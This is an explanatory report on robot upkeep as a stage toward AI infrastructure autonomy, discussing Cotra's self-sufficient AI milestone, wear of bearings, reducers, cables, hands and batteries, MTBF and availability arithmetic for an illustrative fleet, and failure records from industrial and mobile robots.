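# Who Maintains the Maintenance Robots: Fleet Upkeep as a Stage in AI Infrastructure Autonomy

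## Background: robots that maintain infrastructure need maintenance too

Robot upkeep keeps robots able to do their jobs. It includes finding failed parts, repairing or replacing them, and checking afterwards that a robot's arm still moves to the positions its software specifies. Several researchers have asked when AI systems might reach infrastructure autonomy, the condition in which AI systems and machines keep computing and power running without human labor. Software cannot change a fan or splice a cable, so accounts of that condition usually rely on robots, which wear out and need upkeep themselves.

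Suppose a data center uses a wheeled robot with one arm to replace failed servers. After some thousands of hours, a bearing in the robot's wrist breaks up and the wrist seizes. Servers keep failing at the same rate, but the robot can no longer turn its gripper to reach the latches. Someone has to diagnose the wrist, find a spare, fit it and test it. If a human technician does this, the data center still depends on human labor, even though no human touches a server.

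On May 27, 2026, the motor current rose in Canadarm2, the International Space Station's large robotic arm, and the arm failed to move as expected, SpaceQ reported. On June 30, 34 days later, the astronauts Chris Williams and Jessica Meir replaced a wrist joint with a spare stored on the station's exterior. The spacewalk lasted 7 hours and 20 minutes, according to NASA's *Astronauts Repair Canadarm2 Robotic Arm and Complete Spacewalk*. A 25-year-old arm in orbit is an extreme case, but the wait for a repair can be much longer than the repair on the ground too.

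### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". It is the most demanding version of infrastructure without people. She means a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure behind them: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and "robots that can build and maintain that stack". This AI population would be self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

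Cotra's condition is stricter than infrastructure autonomy. A data center and a power plant that ran for years on their existing chips, without growing, would meet the standard for infrastructure autonomy but not Cotra's.

Cotra mentions the maintenance robots but doesn't explicitly say that they need maintenance too. Read strictly, "that stack" is the industry that makes and powers chips, and only the word "indefinitely" implies repairing the robots themselves. She was more explicit later in 2026, in a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), when she included maintaining and manufacturing robots among the jobs that call for general-purpose robotics. She called self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who doubts that robots will soon be durable and cheap to repair, gave it less than a 10% chance within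 twenty.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need in order to survive physically without people, including self-repair, self-diagnosis and a supply of spare parts. The list is sensible, but the paper's ratings of how hard each technology would be to achieve came from chatbots, so they are poor evidence about timing. People who think about this question know that robots break, but they tend to mention it only briefly.

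### The stages

It helps to split the physical work into five stages. The order of the list is not an order in time.

- Data-center upkeep: replacing servers, cables, fans and pumps, and restoring network links.
- Power-plant and grid upkeep: servicing turbines, transformers, switches and lines.
- Robot upkeep: diagnosing, repairing and recalibrating the robots that do the other work.
- Manufacture of machine parts: making the bearings, gears, motors and batteries that go into robots, and also into pumps, fans and turbines.
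- Chip production: turning high-purity quartz into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and running the factories that do so.

Companies have begun testing robots for data-center upkeep. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes at Microsoft Research for repairing faulty network links, a common chore. Technicians first unplug the optical transceiver, the small module that joins a fiber cable to a switch, and plug it back in. If the fault keeps returning, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber, then replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the switch or network card. The prototype robots do the unplugging, inspecting and cleaning, and call for a human when they can't get a part clean. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Those robots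 are still slower than technicians and work under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED. Fortune (2026) reported that four-legged robots also patrol data centers, but their job is to spot security threats and send back video.

### Why robot upkeep is easy to leave out

A robot that maintains a data center is also equipment that needs maintenance. A data center's maintenance plan has never had to cover a technician's injured wrist, because the wrist heals on its own or is treated at a hospital. If a robot replaces the technician, the plan also has to cover the robot's repairs and upkeep.

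The usual way of grading automation also leaves out the upkeep of the robots. Hong and colleagues adapt the scale used for self-driving cars. At Level 0, technicians do everything by hand. At Level 1 they operate automated devices, at Level 2 robots carry out specialized tasks under supervision or remote control, and at Level 3 robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision. Level 4 is full automation, where every repair in the data center happens without human supervision. An operator could meet that definition while people repaired the robots in a workshop next door, because the term "self-maintaining" covers the servers and the network but not the robots. Microsoft draws the same boundary on its project page, which describes robots looking after data-center hardware from rack assembly through repair to decommissioning.

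Hong and colleagues mention robot maintenance twice but offer no design or measurement for either point. They observe that small robots with shared parts are easier to maintain than one large robot, and they want to avoid turning today's data-center technicians into robot technicians. Meta already has a small version of this maintenance need. Workers there told WIRED about downtime for recharging and about having to move some machines between buildings by hand.

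Another reason is that robot failures can look rare. Turyshev (2026) is one of the few authors to budget for them explicitly, in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*. The design is for an orbital data center that delivers one megawatt of computing power. It includes 12 major robot units or joint sets, each with an assumed failure rate of 0.10 a year, so robots account for 1.2 of about 70 unplanned replacements a year, or less than 2%. But a robot unit weighs 100 kilograms and takes 8 to 20 hours to replace, while a computing cartridge weighs 25 kilograms and takes about an hour. Robots therefore make up about a tenth of the unplanned replacements by mass and 11 to 14% by working time, which a planner who counted only failures would miss. These figures all come from design inputs, not flight experience.

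Some machinery has space set aside for servicing its robots. IBM sells a tape library, a cabinet in which robots fetch data cartridges, with two robots and built-in service bays, though someone still has to do the repairs.

### What a robot consists of, and three levels of upkeep

A robot that could work in a data center has a frame, a battery or other power supply, a computer, cameras and other sensors, cables, and a hand or gripper. Actuators move the joints between its rigid pieces. An actuator usually combines a motor, a reducer, bearings, a position sensor and drive electronics in one housing. The reducer is a gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. The position sensor measures the joint's angle so that the controller can correct it. Damage to any of these parts can leave an arm weak, inaccurate or stuck.

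Repairing the seized wrist can mean very different things. The simplest repair is module exchange, which means replacing the whole wrist with a working one. The Canadarm2 repair was a module exchange, as was an earlier repair on the same arm in 2002. In NASA's account of the 2002 spacewalk, Franklin Chang-Diaz and Philippe Perrin lined up the new joint with its neighbor, tightened six bolts, and turned one more bolt to connect the power, data and video lines. The arm's designers had made this exchange easy. Turyshev asks for the same in orbital maintenance robots, with joints, cameras, controllers, cables and grippers built as removable standard modules. Batteries, hands and whole limbs can be modules too.

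Module exchange replaces a broken wrist without repairing it. Component repair, the second level, means opening the wrist and replacing the faulty bearing, gear, cable or circuit board. This takes finer tools and cleaner conditions than module exchange, and the repairer has to know which part failed. The third level, parts manufacture, means making new bearings, gears, motors, batteries and electronics.

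Each level of maintenance depends on the next. Module exchange requires spare modules, such as wrists, which component repair supplies by fixing broken ones. Component repair in turn requires new parts, such as bearings. The robot upkeep stage covers module exchange and component repair. Parts manufacture belongs to the next stage, the manufacture of machine parts, and for the robots' electronics it also involves chip production.

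At either of the first two levels, the robot needs calibration after the new part is installed, which means measuring and correcting the difference between where its software places its parts and where they are. A new wrist never sits exactly where the old one did, and an error of a fraction of a degree at the joint causes a position error that grows with distance along the arm.

### MTBF, MTTR and availability

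Engineers describe how often machines fail, and how long they stay broken, with three quantities.

Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the total operating hours of a population divided by its number of failures. If ten robots run for 1,000 hours each and have five failures among them, the MTBF is 10,000 / 5 = 2,000 hours. MTBF is a rate for a group and does not predict the life of one machine, and in this example no robot has run for 2,000 hours. It also does not show the effect of age. Some machines fail early because of a manufacturing fault and others fail late because of wear, so Turyshev uses MTBF only as a summary and prefers failure rates that change with time.

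Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure to the return to work. Suppose three repairs take 1, 2 and 3 hours, and a fourth takes 42 because nobody has the right spare. The MTTR is 48 / 4 = 12 hours, and the missing spare accounts for most of it. Turyshev's figure of 8 to 20 hours for a robot unit leaves out queues and the wait for resupply, so it is shorter than the MTTR as defined here.

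Availability is the share of time a machine is able to work:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

With the two figures above, availability is 2,000 / 2,012, or 99.4%. An operator can raise it by building robots that fail less often or by repairing them faster.

Having several robots helps too. Turyshev considers a group of four, each available 95% of the time, any two of which can carry out a critical repair. If they fail independently, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. Turyshev rightly calls this optimistic, since robots that share software, rails, tools or a power supply can all stop at once.

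### An illustrative fleet

To illustrate the arithmetic, this section uses a hypothetical fleet of 200 robots. Each robot has 20 powered joints and operates for 6,000 hours per year, and the joints last 20,000 operating hours on average.

The fleet's 4,000 joints run for a combined 24 million hours a year. Once the joints are of mixed ages, so that failures arrive at a steady pace, a mean joint life of 20,000 hours gives 24 million / 20,000 = 1,200 joint failures a year, a little more than three every day. Each joint lasts more than three years on average, but each robot has twenty of them, so it goes to the workshop about six times a year for joint failures alone. Trouble with batteries, cables or hands would add to that.

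The effect of these failures depends on how long each one keeps a robot out of action. Under the same assumptions, a robot works for about 61 days between joint failures. If each failure puts it out of action for one day, availability is 61 / 62, or 98%, and about 197 of the 200 robots are available at any time. If each failure took the 34 days that Canadarm2 waited for its new joint, availability would be 61 / 95, or 64%, and only 128 robots would be available.

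Turyshev assumes that a joint set fails once in ten years, about one-sixtieth of the rate of six failures per robot per year. The two rates do not count quite the same thing, and Turyshev's robots work fewer hours, about 3,500 a year. Most of the gap remains after allowing for that. Only records from working robots can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### The question of order

Robots could take over the five stages in more than one order. An operator might automate server repair first and keep people to repair the robots, which would move some of the human labor from the server hall to the workshop. A large store of spare modules might let robots run a site alone for as long as the spares last. Or robot upkeep might be automated early, since a company with thousands of robots has an obvious reason to stop paying people to repair them.

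The stages also depend on one another in a circle. Robots need bearings and chips, the factories that make them need power and maintenance, and under infrastructure autonomy robots do the maintenance. But people may keep doing a job even when robots are able to do it. Cotra gives the example of power plants that people still maintain although AI systems could do it through robots. If those people died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy enough robots to save the grid. Robot workshops could be in the same position, with human technicians still doing repairs that the robots could do on each other.

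Do robots need to be able to maintain one another before they can permanently take over data centers, grids and factories, can that ability come later, or must the two stages advance together? The answer may be different for replacing a robot's wrist than for making the bearing inside it.

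## What wears out in a robot

A bearing caused the wrist failure in the earlier example. Engineers can calculate wear better for bearings than for any other part, and a similar calculation works for one main type of reducer. For most other parts, the best available figure is a replacement interval in a manual or the length of a laboratory test.

### Bearings

The balls or rollers in a bearing run along tracks in an inner and an outer ring, and each pass stresses the metal. After millions of passes, the metal fatigues and scales of it break off, which engineers call flaking. The first sign may be noise, vibration, heat or a shaft that is harder to turn.

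NSK's *Dynamic Load Ratings and Fatigue Life*, from a large bearing maker, gives the standard formula for ball bearings:

L10 = (C/P)^3 million revolutions

L10 is the life that 90% of identical bearings reach before flaking starts. For ball bearings, it equals (C/P)^3 million revolutions, where P is the load in newtons and C is the basic dynamic load rating that makers publish for each bearing. C is the constant load at which L10 is exactly one million revolutions. Halving the load multiplies the life by 2^3 = 8. For roller bearings the exponent is 10/3, so halving the load gives about ten times the life.

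A ball bearing with a dynamic load rating (C) of 5,000 newtons that carries 500 newtons has an L10 life of (5,000/500)^3 = 1,000 million revolutions, or about 16,700 hours at 1,000 revolutions per minute. Halving the load to 250 newtons would extend that to about 133,000 hours.

Most bearings last much longer than L10. The average life is about five times as long, according to Maintenance World, a trade publication. But the formula, from the standard ISO 281, covers only fatigue. It leaves out wear, corrosion and damage from electric currents, according to the standard's summary (ISO, 2007). A bearing that has lost its grease or let in dust can fail long before the end of its calculated life.

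### Reducers

Many compact robot joints use a strain wave reducer. The motor turns the wave generator, an oval hub with a thin ball bearing around it. The wave generator sits inside the flexspline, a thin, flexible cup with teeth on the outside, and pushes those teeth into a rigid toothed ring. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth. A cup with 200 teeth turns once for every 100 turns of the motor.

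The ball bearing on the hub usually sets the life of the whole gear. Harmonic Drive's *Gear Units CSF-2UP*, a maker's catalogue, gives this formula:

Life in hours = Ln × (Tr/Tav)^3 × (Nr/Nav)

Tr is the rated torque (turning force) and Tav the average torque at the output. Nr and Nav are the rated and average speeds at the input. Ln is the life at rated torque and speed. For most of the company's series, the L10 value of Ln is 7,000 hours and the L50 value, which half the gears should reach, is 35,000 hours. For two sturdier series, the corresponding values are 10,000 and 50,000 hours.

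Doubling a gear's speed halves its life, while doubling the torque cuts it to an eighth. A 26% increase in average torque halves it. In a worked example from Harmonic Drive's *Engineering Data SHD-2SH Units* (2019), a gear carries 319 newton-meters against a rated 294, which shortens its life by more than a fifth. But it runs at 1,440 revolutions per minute instead of the rated 2,000, which more than makes up for the loss, giving it an L50 of 38,054 hours.

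The flexible cup has a separate limit. It bends twice in every turn of the motor, and a collision or emergency stop makes it bend under far more torque than usual. Harmonic Drive allows 10,000 of these overloaded bends before the cup risks cracking from fatigue. In the worked example, 1,190 emergency stops of 0.15 seconds each would reach that limit. A single shock of 16 or 17 times the rated torque can bend the cup permanently.

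Planetary reducers, in which a central sun gear drives several gears around it, are just as sensitive to load. In the *BiPathCPG* (2026) tests, a small planetary gearbox swung a weight for 12 hours at a peak torque of about 8 newton-meters and showed negligible wear. At a peak of about 28 newton-meters, the teeth of its sun gear stripped after 45 minutes. A conventional gearbox with the same first stage lasted 37 minutes.

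With gears like these, the first sign of wear is often backlash, or play between the teeth. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) reports a 60-hour test of a 3D-printed actuator in which backlash grew steadily but stayed within acceptable limits. The result is encouraging for a cheap printed part, but the test covered only 0.3% of the 20,000-hour joint life assumed for the illustrative fleet.

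Industrial gearboxes last much longer. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for the IRB 6700, a large factory arm, lists an expected gearbox life of 40,000 hours. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* for a robot with parallel-rod arms calls for replacing the main gearboxes and motors every 20,000 hours.

### Lubricant

Grease and oil break down with heat, collect metal particles and leak out past seals. A greasy joint is an early warning, and *Robot Periodic Maintenance Specification* (2023) lists a worn reducer seal as one possible cause.

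Harmonic Drive recommends changing its standard greases after about 850 million motor turns at 40 °C. At the rated speed of 2,000 revolutions per minute, that is about 7,000 hours, the same as the gear's L10 life. Hotter grease needs changing sooner, and the interval falls with the cube of torque, as the gear's life does. Changing the grease requires taking the gear completely apart and cleaning it, so a fleet limited to module exchange would have to swap the whole actuator instead.

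Very small movements can also cause damage. When the bearing on the output side swings back and forth by less than 5 degrees, the grease may not reach all the surfaces, and the metal can corrode where it rubs. A robot that stands in place for hours, making small corrections to its balance, could wear its ankles this way.

### Motors

Most robot motors have no brushes to wear down, so they usually age through heat and bearing wear. Heat slowly breaks down the insulation on the copper windings until they short-circuit. Beforehand, the motor may run hotter or draw more current for the same movement, as Canadarm2's did before its joint replacement.

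Researchers have more often measured how hard a humanoid's motors can work than how long they last. *RAIPAL* (2026) drove each joint of a humanoid arm at constant current to find the torque it could sustain without overheating. The robot then moved two 5-kilogram discs, one per arm, for 25 minutes. These tests help designers keep the motors cool, but they don't measure how many hours the motors will last.

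A failure in a neighboring part can also damage a motor. On some versions of the IRB 6700, oil appears at a small hole in the motor's flange if the seal between gearbox and motor leaks. A second seal still protects the motor at that point, but ABB recommends replacing the motor at a convenient time.

### Cables, circuit boards and sensors

Every time a joint moves, the cables running through it bend. The copper strands fatigue, and the outer jacket rubs against the frame. Exposed wires on robot fingers also snag, and *ISyHand* (2025) notes that one broken wire can disable the whole circuit. Damaged cables and worn connectors are hard to find because the faults they cause often come and go.

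ABB expects the cable harness of the IRB 6700 to last 40,000 hours in normal use and 20,000 in extreme use, such as feeding a press. Yaskawa tells owners of its MH24 arm to replace the internal wiring at 24,000 hours.

Circuit boards fail when solder joints crack from repeated heating and cooling, or when capacitors dry out. A board may restart unexpectedly or report errors first, but it can also fail without warning. ABB's table of expected component lives for the IRB 6700 includes cables, gearboxes and the device that balances the arm's weight, but no circuit boards.

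In many industrial arms, a small backup battery preserves the position sensors' readings while the power is off. If the battery runs flat, the robot loses its joints' zero positions and needs recalibration. ABB's *Product manual* (2022) for the IRB 120, a small arm, gives a typical battery life of 36 months if the robot is switched off two days a week, but 18 months if it is switched off 16 hours a day. One version of the arm gives a warning when less than two months of backup remain.

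### Hands and fingers

A robot's hands touch everything it handles, and they have small motors, thin cables and soft skin packed into a small space. In many designs, motors in the forearm pull the fingers with cords called tendons, which stretch and go slack.

*ORCA* (2025) describes a tendon-driven hand that made 2,250 grasps in 2.5 hours without a breakdown, after which its designers stopped the test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a longer run, in which the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps and sensor wires snapped on three after about 4,500 to 7,000. At the pace of the first test, all of this damage would occur within eight hours. The tendons also need tightening by hand after prolonged use.

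Other hands have lasted longer under easier conditions. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes one that opened and closed more than 400,000 times, over about 90 hours of motion, without a cable failure. The paper concludes that cable wear is not a practical limit. That is reasonable for a research laboratory, but a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). Makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, which such a robot would reach in one to two months.

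The survey rightly warns against reading that as a replacement interval, because the tests and the real work may differ in load and in what counts as a failure. Heavy loads can wear out a hand far sooner. Companies that install robots reported that popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. But a data-center robot may grasp things far less often than a warehouse robot. At an assumed 500 light grasps a day, 300,000 cycles would last 600 days.

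### Batteries

A lithium-ion battery ages in two ways. Cycle aging comes from use, because each charge and discharge strains the electrodes and uses up a little of the lithium that stores energy. Calendar aging happens even in an unused battery, through slow chemical reactions that speed up when it is hot or fully charged. Both reduce the energy the battery can hold, so the first sign is usually a shorter running time.

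According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026), a humanoid's battery pack can hold well over 1 kilowatt-hour, the level at which some safety standards begin to treat a battery as large. Exponent warns that frequent fast charging, temperature changes and the robot's movement affect how the pack ages, and that falls and moisture need testing too. It gives no lifetime for such packs, so the figures in this example are assumptions.

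Suppose a battery pack runs a robot for four hours per charge, loses 20% of its capacity over 1,500 full cycles, and loses another 2% a year from calendar aging. The owner retires it at 80% of its original capacity. A robot in the illustrative fleet works 6,000 hours a year, so it needs 1,500 charges. Its pack would last about 11 months, and the 200 robots would use up about 220 packs a year. Sharing packs between robots would not change that number much, because it would spread the same charges over more packs.

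A spare pack in storage would take ten years to lose the same 20%. Spares therefore age even when unused, which matters for anyone hoping to run a site from a large stockpile. Grease also ages in storage, and Harmonic Drive sets a maximum storage time of five years for its greases, even in sealed containers.

### Scheduled work on industrial arms

Makers of industrial arms publish maintenance schedules based on long experience. The table combines the schedules above with ABB (2014) on the IRB 6700's oil, *Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms* on a FANUC arm, and DENSO Robotics' *Interval and Purposes*.

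| Part | Work | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox oil, IRB 6700 | Change | 20,000 hours (ABB) |
| Joint grease, MH24 | Refill; full exchange | 6,000 hours; 12,000 hours (Yaskawa) |
| Joint grease, FANUC arm | Replace | 11,520 hours or 3 years, whichever comes first (*Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms*) |
| Sensor backup battery | Replace | 2 years (DENSO Robotics); 36 months or at a low-battery alert on one version of the IRB 120 (ABB); 36,000 hours or at an alarm (Yaskawa) |
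| Toothed drive belts, IRB 120 | Inspect | 36 months (ABB) |
| Internal cables, MH24 | Replace | 24,000 hours (Yaskawa) |
| Whole robot | Overhaul | About 30,000 hours for the IRB 120 (ABB); about 40,000 for the IRB 6700 (ABB) |

Belts carry motion from a motor to a joint. A technician checks them for damage and measures their tension. On the IRB 120's third joint, the tension should be 18 to 19.7 newtons for a new belt and 12.5 to 14.3 newtons for a used one.

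If the illustrative fleet followed Yaskawa's schedule, each of its 4,000 joints would need greasing once a year. That makes more than three greasings for each of the 1,200 joint failures, although all 20 of a robot's joints could be greased in one visit. Better design can reduce this work. The model before the IRB 6700 needed its first oil change on several joints after only 6,000 hours, and Schneider Electric's gearboxes are lubricated for life.

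Fixed intervals also don't account for how hard each robot works. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* promotes using operating data to find the most stressed robots and service them first. ABB sells that service, but the cube laws for bearings and gears support the idea because they imply that identical robots with different loads can wear at very different rates.

### Why many joints make a fragile robot

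A robot that needs all its joints stops when any one of them fails. In the illustrative robot, each joint has an assumed mean life of 20,000 operating hours. If the failure rate is constant, each joint has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing in any hour. The rates of the 20 joints add up:

20 × 1/20,000 = 1/1,000 per hour

The robot therefore has a joint failure about every 1,000 hours. A single joint has a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 hours, but the chance that all 20 last that long is only 37%. For the robot to average 20,000 hours between joint failures, each joint would need a mean life of 400,000 hours.

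The same multiplication applies to all the other parts. HBK's *Building Durable and Reliable Robotics in a Changing World*, a white paper from a company that sells testing tools, describes a robot's reliability as the combined result of hundreds of components. The calculation is too pessimistic for robots that can still do useful work with a stiff finger or a weak wrist.

### What a constant failure rate gets wrong

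With a constant failure rate, an old joint is as good as a new one. This is roughly right for a circuit board that fails at random, but wrong for a belt or a cable that wears out. Engineers often describe such parts with the Weibull distribution, in which the share still working after t hours is

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

The scale η is the time by which 63% of the parts have failed. The shape β describes how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when β = 1, rises when β is above 1, and falls when β is below 1, as happens when manufacturing faults show up early. Engineers at the bearing maker SKF applied Weibull's theory to bearings in work published in 1947 and 1952. Windtech International's *Endurance Calculations for Bearings* credits that work as the basis of today's standards.

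Suppose all 200 illustrative robots start new, and their joints keep a mean life of 20,000 hours but wear out with an assumed β of 3. If each failed joint is replaced with a new one, the fleet would have about 80 joint failures in its first year, 500 in the second, 1,100 in the third and 1,400 in the fourth. The number would eventually settle near 1,200 a year, which is what a constant failure rate would give from the start. An operator who ordered spares based on the first year would have far too few, and the workshop would be busiest when most of the original joints wore out at around the same time.

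Fatigue failures in Harmonic Drive's gears are more spread out over time. The gears' L50 is five times their L10, which corresponds to a β of about 1.17. At that β, there would be about 900 failures in the first year, so a constant rate is a fair approximation. The approximation is worse for parts that tend to wear out at a similar age.

Replacing a working part early can prevent breakdowns if its failure rate rises with age, but it gains nothing if the rate is constant.

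### A bolted-down arm and a humanoid

An industrial arm usually has six joints. If each joint averaged 20,000 hours between failures, at a constant failure rate, the arm would have a joint failure about every 3,300 hours, compared with every 1,000 hours for the illustrative robot. Giving that robot two hands with 22 powered joints each would bring its total to 64 joints and shorten the interval to about 310 hours, even if finger joints were as durable as the rest.

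The arm also works in easier conditions than a humanoid. It draws power through a cable, stands on a fixed base and often repeats the same movement with a known load. A humanoid carries its battery and supports its weight on its leg joints. Its loads change with each task, and people may lean on it or bump into it. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists joint wear, cable fatigue, worn seals, and heat from the motors and onboard computer among the long-term problems.

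Falls add sudden damage to gradual wear. Shocks can damage even fixed robot arms. ABB warns that hitting a mechanical stop can shorten a gearbox's life, and Schneider Electric has owners replace the upper arms after 1,000 emergency stops. A falling humanoid can put a similar shock through several joints at once, and may also damage its hands or battery.

Makers give industrial arms service intervals of tens of thousands of hours, while the published tests of humanoid actuators and hands described here ran for about 90 hours at most. The 20,000-hour assumption is therefore much safer for a bolted-down arm than for a humanoid. A data center could instead use a wheeled robot with a single arm and a simple gripper, which would have no leg joints and few finger joints to repair and would be less likely to fall over.

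## How often robots fail in practice

Load formulas and service manuals give the expected life of a gear or a cable, but only records from working robots show how often a whole robot stops. In the illustrative fleet of 200 robots, the assumed joint life of 20,000 operating hours leads to 1,200 joint failures a year. If each robot failed as rarely as one of Turyshev's orbital joint sets, the fleet would have about 34 failures a year.

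### Failures and resets

A robot may stop because a gear has broken, or because its gripper missed a box and the program halted. The broken gear requires a spare part and a repair, while the missed box may require only a reset. Many records count both as failures, which can greatly change the reported failure rate.

Suppose each robot in the illustrative fleet also stops once every 100 operating hours for a five-minute reset, and each joint repair takes a day. In 1.2 million robot-hours a year, the fleet would have 12,000 resets and 1,200 repairs. The MTBF is 91 hours (1.2 million / 13,200) if every stop counts as a failure, and 1,000 hours if only joint failures count. Resets make up 91% of the stops but only about 3% of the lost time.

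Software might handle many of the resets remotely, but a repair needs a spare part and a working robot to fit it. Some stops need no repair but still require a person or another robot to go there, as when a robot drops a part under a rack or falls over without damage.

### Industrial arms

Makers of industrial robot arms have claimed mean times between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). Plant records show much shorter times.

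*Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) uses seven years of maintenance data from one car assembly plant and compares the number of failures with the hours each robot ran. A robot's chance of running 10,000 hours without a failure ranged from 15% to 62%. For 20,000 hours the range was 2% to 39%. The study assumes a constant failure rate, so the MTBF follows from the share R still working after t hours:

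MTBF = −t / ln R

With t = 10,000 hours, an R of 15% gives an MTBF of about 5,300 hours, and an R of 62% gives about 20,900. The 20,000-hour figures give almost the same range, so the plant's robots had MTBFs of roughly 5,000 to 21,000 hours. An arm with an MTBF of 40,000 hours, the lowest that makers claim, would have a 78% chance of running 10,000 hours without a failure. The best paint robots had about half that arm's MTBF, and the worst had about an eighth.

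The makers' figures may still be accurate. A maker may count only breakdowns of the arm itself, under a moderate load and with all scheduled maintenance done, while a plant's maintenance log may also include a loose cable or a fault that a technician cleared in minutes. An operator has to deal with the failures in the log, so the plant's figure is better for planning.

How engineers treat early failures can also raise an MTBF. They often describe a machine's failure rate with a bathtub curve, which starts high because of manufacturing faults, flattens out, and rises again as parts wear out. In *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve on industrial robots*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2020) fitted such a curve to an existing robot's fault records to find where the early failures ended. They screened the data accordingly, then adjusted the resulting failure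 rate to predict a new model's. They forecast a higher MTBF for the new model than the old robot had. The method needs failure data from an earlier, similar robot, so it can't be used for a completely new design.

Screening out early failures could greatly increase a fleet's calculated MTBF. Suppose 100 robots have 30 failures in their first 1,000 hours and 20 in the next 9,000. The MTBF is 1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000 hours over the whole period, but 900,000 / 20 = 45,000 hours without the first 1,000. Leaving out early failures is reasonable for studying how a mature machine behaves. It is a poor choice for a fleet that keeps installing new or rebuilt actuators, because some of its parts are always in their first 1,000 hours.

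The paint-shop record also gives a rough check on the illustrative fleet. If the paint robots had six joints each and every failure was in a joint, each joint averaged about 31,000 to 126,000 hours between failures. Some failures were probably in other parts, so the joints may have been more reliable than that. A robot with 20 joints of that quality would have a joint failure every 1,600 to 6,300 hours, and the fleet would have about 190 to 770 a year instead of the assumed 1,200. The assumed 20,000-hour joint life therefore looks pessimistic for arms bolted to a factory floor, though Turyshev's rate still looks very optimistic.

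### Most stoppages start outside the arm

An industrial arm usually works in a cell with tools, clamps, conveyors and sensors, and any of them can stop the work. Sickler, who was president of a company selling robot-monitoring software, cites a journal study and data from more than 400 factories. The average cell ran for 87 minutes before stopping and was down 12% of the time. Those figures are consistent with an average stop of about 12 minutes.

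Four out of five stops came from something other than the robot, such as a conveyor, a faulty sensor or a paint gun. Workers fixed three quarters of these within 12 minutes. Among the robot's own problems, 25% were broken parts such as gears and bearings, and 45% were position errors, often because something bumped the equipment or the robot crashed into it. The rest included program and sensor faults.

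Sickler's percentages look implausible when combined. If a fifth of the stops came from the robot and a quarter of those from broken parts, one stop in 20 was a mechanical breakdown. At one stop every 87 minutes, a robot would break down about every 29 hours, which is hard to believe when even the worst paint-shop robots averaged about 5,000 hours between failures. Sickler also treats shares of stops as shares of lost time, although broken robots take much longer to fix, according to the same article. Sickler had a product to sell, too. The general pattern is more credible than the exact numbers.

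*Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines* (Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues, 2025) supports the pattern with separate data from one robotic welding cell at a car-parts supplier, covering 2020 to 2022. The cell's availability was 70 to 72%, while production needed 97%. The supplier's records list 460 maintenance faults over the three years. Water faults were the most common, with 95, followed by faults in dressing the tips of the welding electrodes, with 80. Clamps caused 60, as did light curtains, which stop the cell when someone reaches in. Only 50, or 11%, were recorded as a stuck robot, and those entries don't distinguish a broken part from a stop that needed a reset.

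These fault counts are more useful than the paper's downtime totals. Alaka and colleagues list about 77 hours of downtime over three years, far too little for a cell that was unavailable more than a quarter of the time.

Like the clamps and electrodes, a server-repair robot's gripper, cameras, tools and charging dock can halt repairs even when every joint works. A fleet plan that covers only actuators could therefore miss most stoppages.

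### What an MTBF does not mean

Sickler quotes a claim that "a new robot will run up to 43 years before it fails." The figure probably comes from dividing a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100,000 hours by about 2,300 working hours a year. That treats MTBF as the life of one robot, which is the most common way to misread it.

Suppose 1,000 robots each run for 1,000 hours and have 20 failures among them. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 hours. But no robot ran for more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks around the clock, so the test doesn't show how often robots fail after 5,000 hours of use, let alone 50,000.

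What happens later depends on why the 20 robots failed. If failures are random and the rate stays constant, 37% of the robots will reach 50,000 hours without one. But suppose the failures are the first signs of wear, with the Weibull shape β = 3 assumed earlier for worn joints. About 2% of the robots failed by 1,000 hours, so:

(1,000/η)^3 = 0.0202

This gives a scale η of about 3,700 hours, and the average robot would first fail after about 3,300 hours. The same 20 failures are consistent with both an MTBF of 50,000 hours during the test and a wave of breakdowns a few months later.

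Even if the failure rate is constant, chance variation in a count of 20 failures means the true MTBF could plausibly be anywhere from about 32,000 to 82,000 hours. With only two or three failures, the range would be much wider.

A high MTBF also depends on maintenance. ABB recommends overhauling its IRB 6700 arm after about 40,000 hours. An arm with a claimed MTBF of 100,000 hours might run that long without a breakdown but would still need the overhaul.

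### Mobile robots

The best-known record of mobile robot failures, Carlson and Murphy's *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (2003), is more than 20 years old. It covers two years of failures in 13 robots, of seven models from three manufacturers, used in a variety of environments. The mean time between failures averaged 8 hours, and availability was under 50%, which by the usual formula implies an average repair time of more than 8 hours. Among robots used in the field, the platform itself caused 42% of failures and the control system caused 29%.

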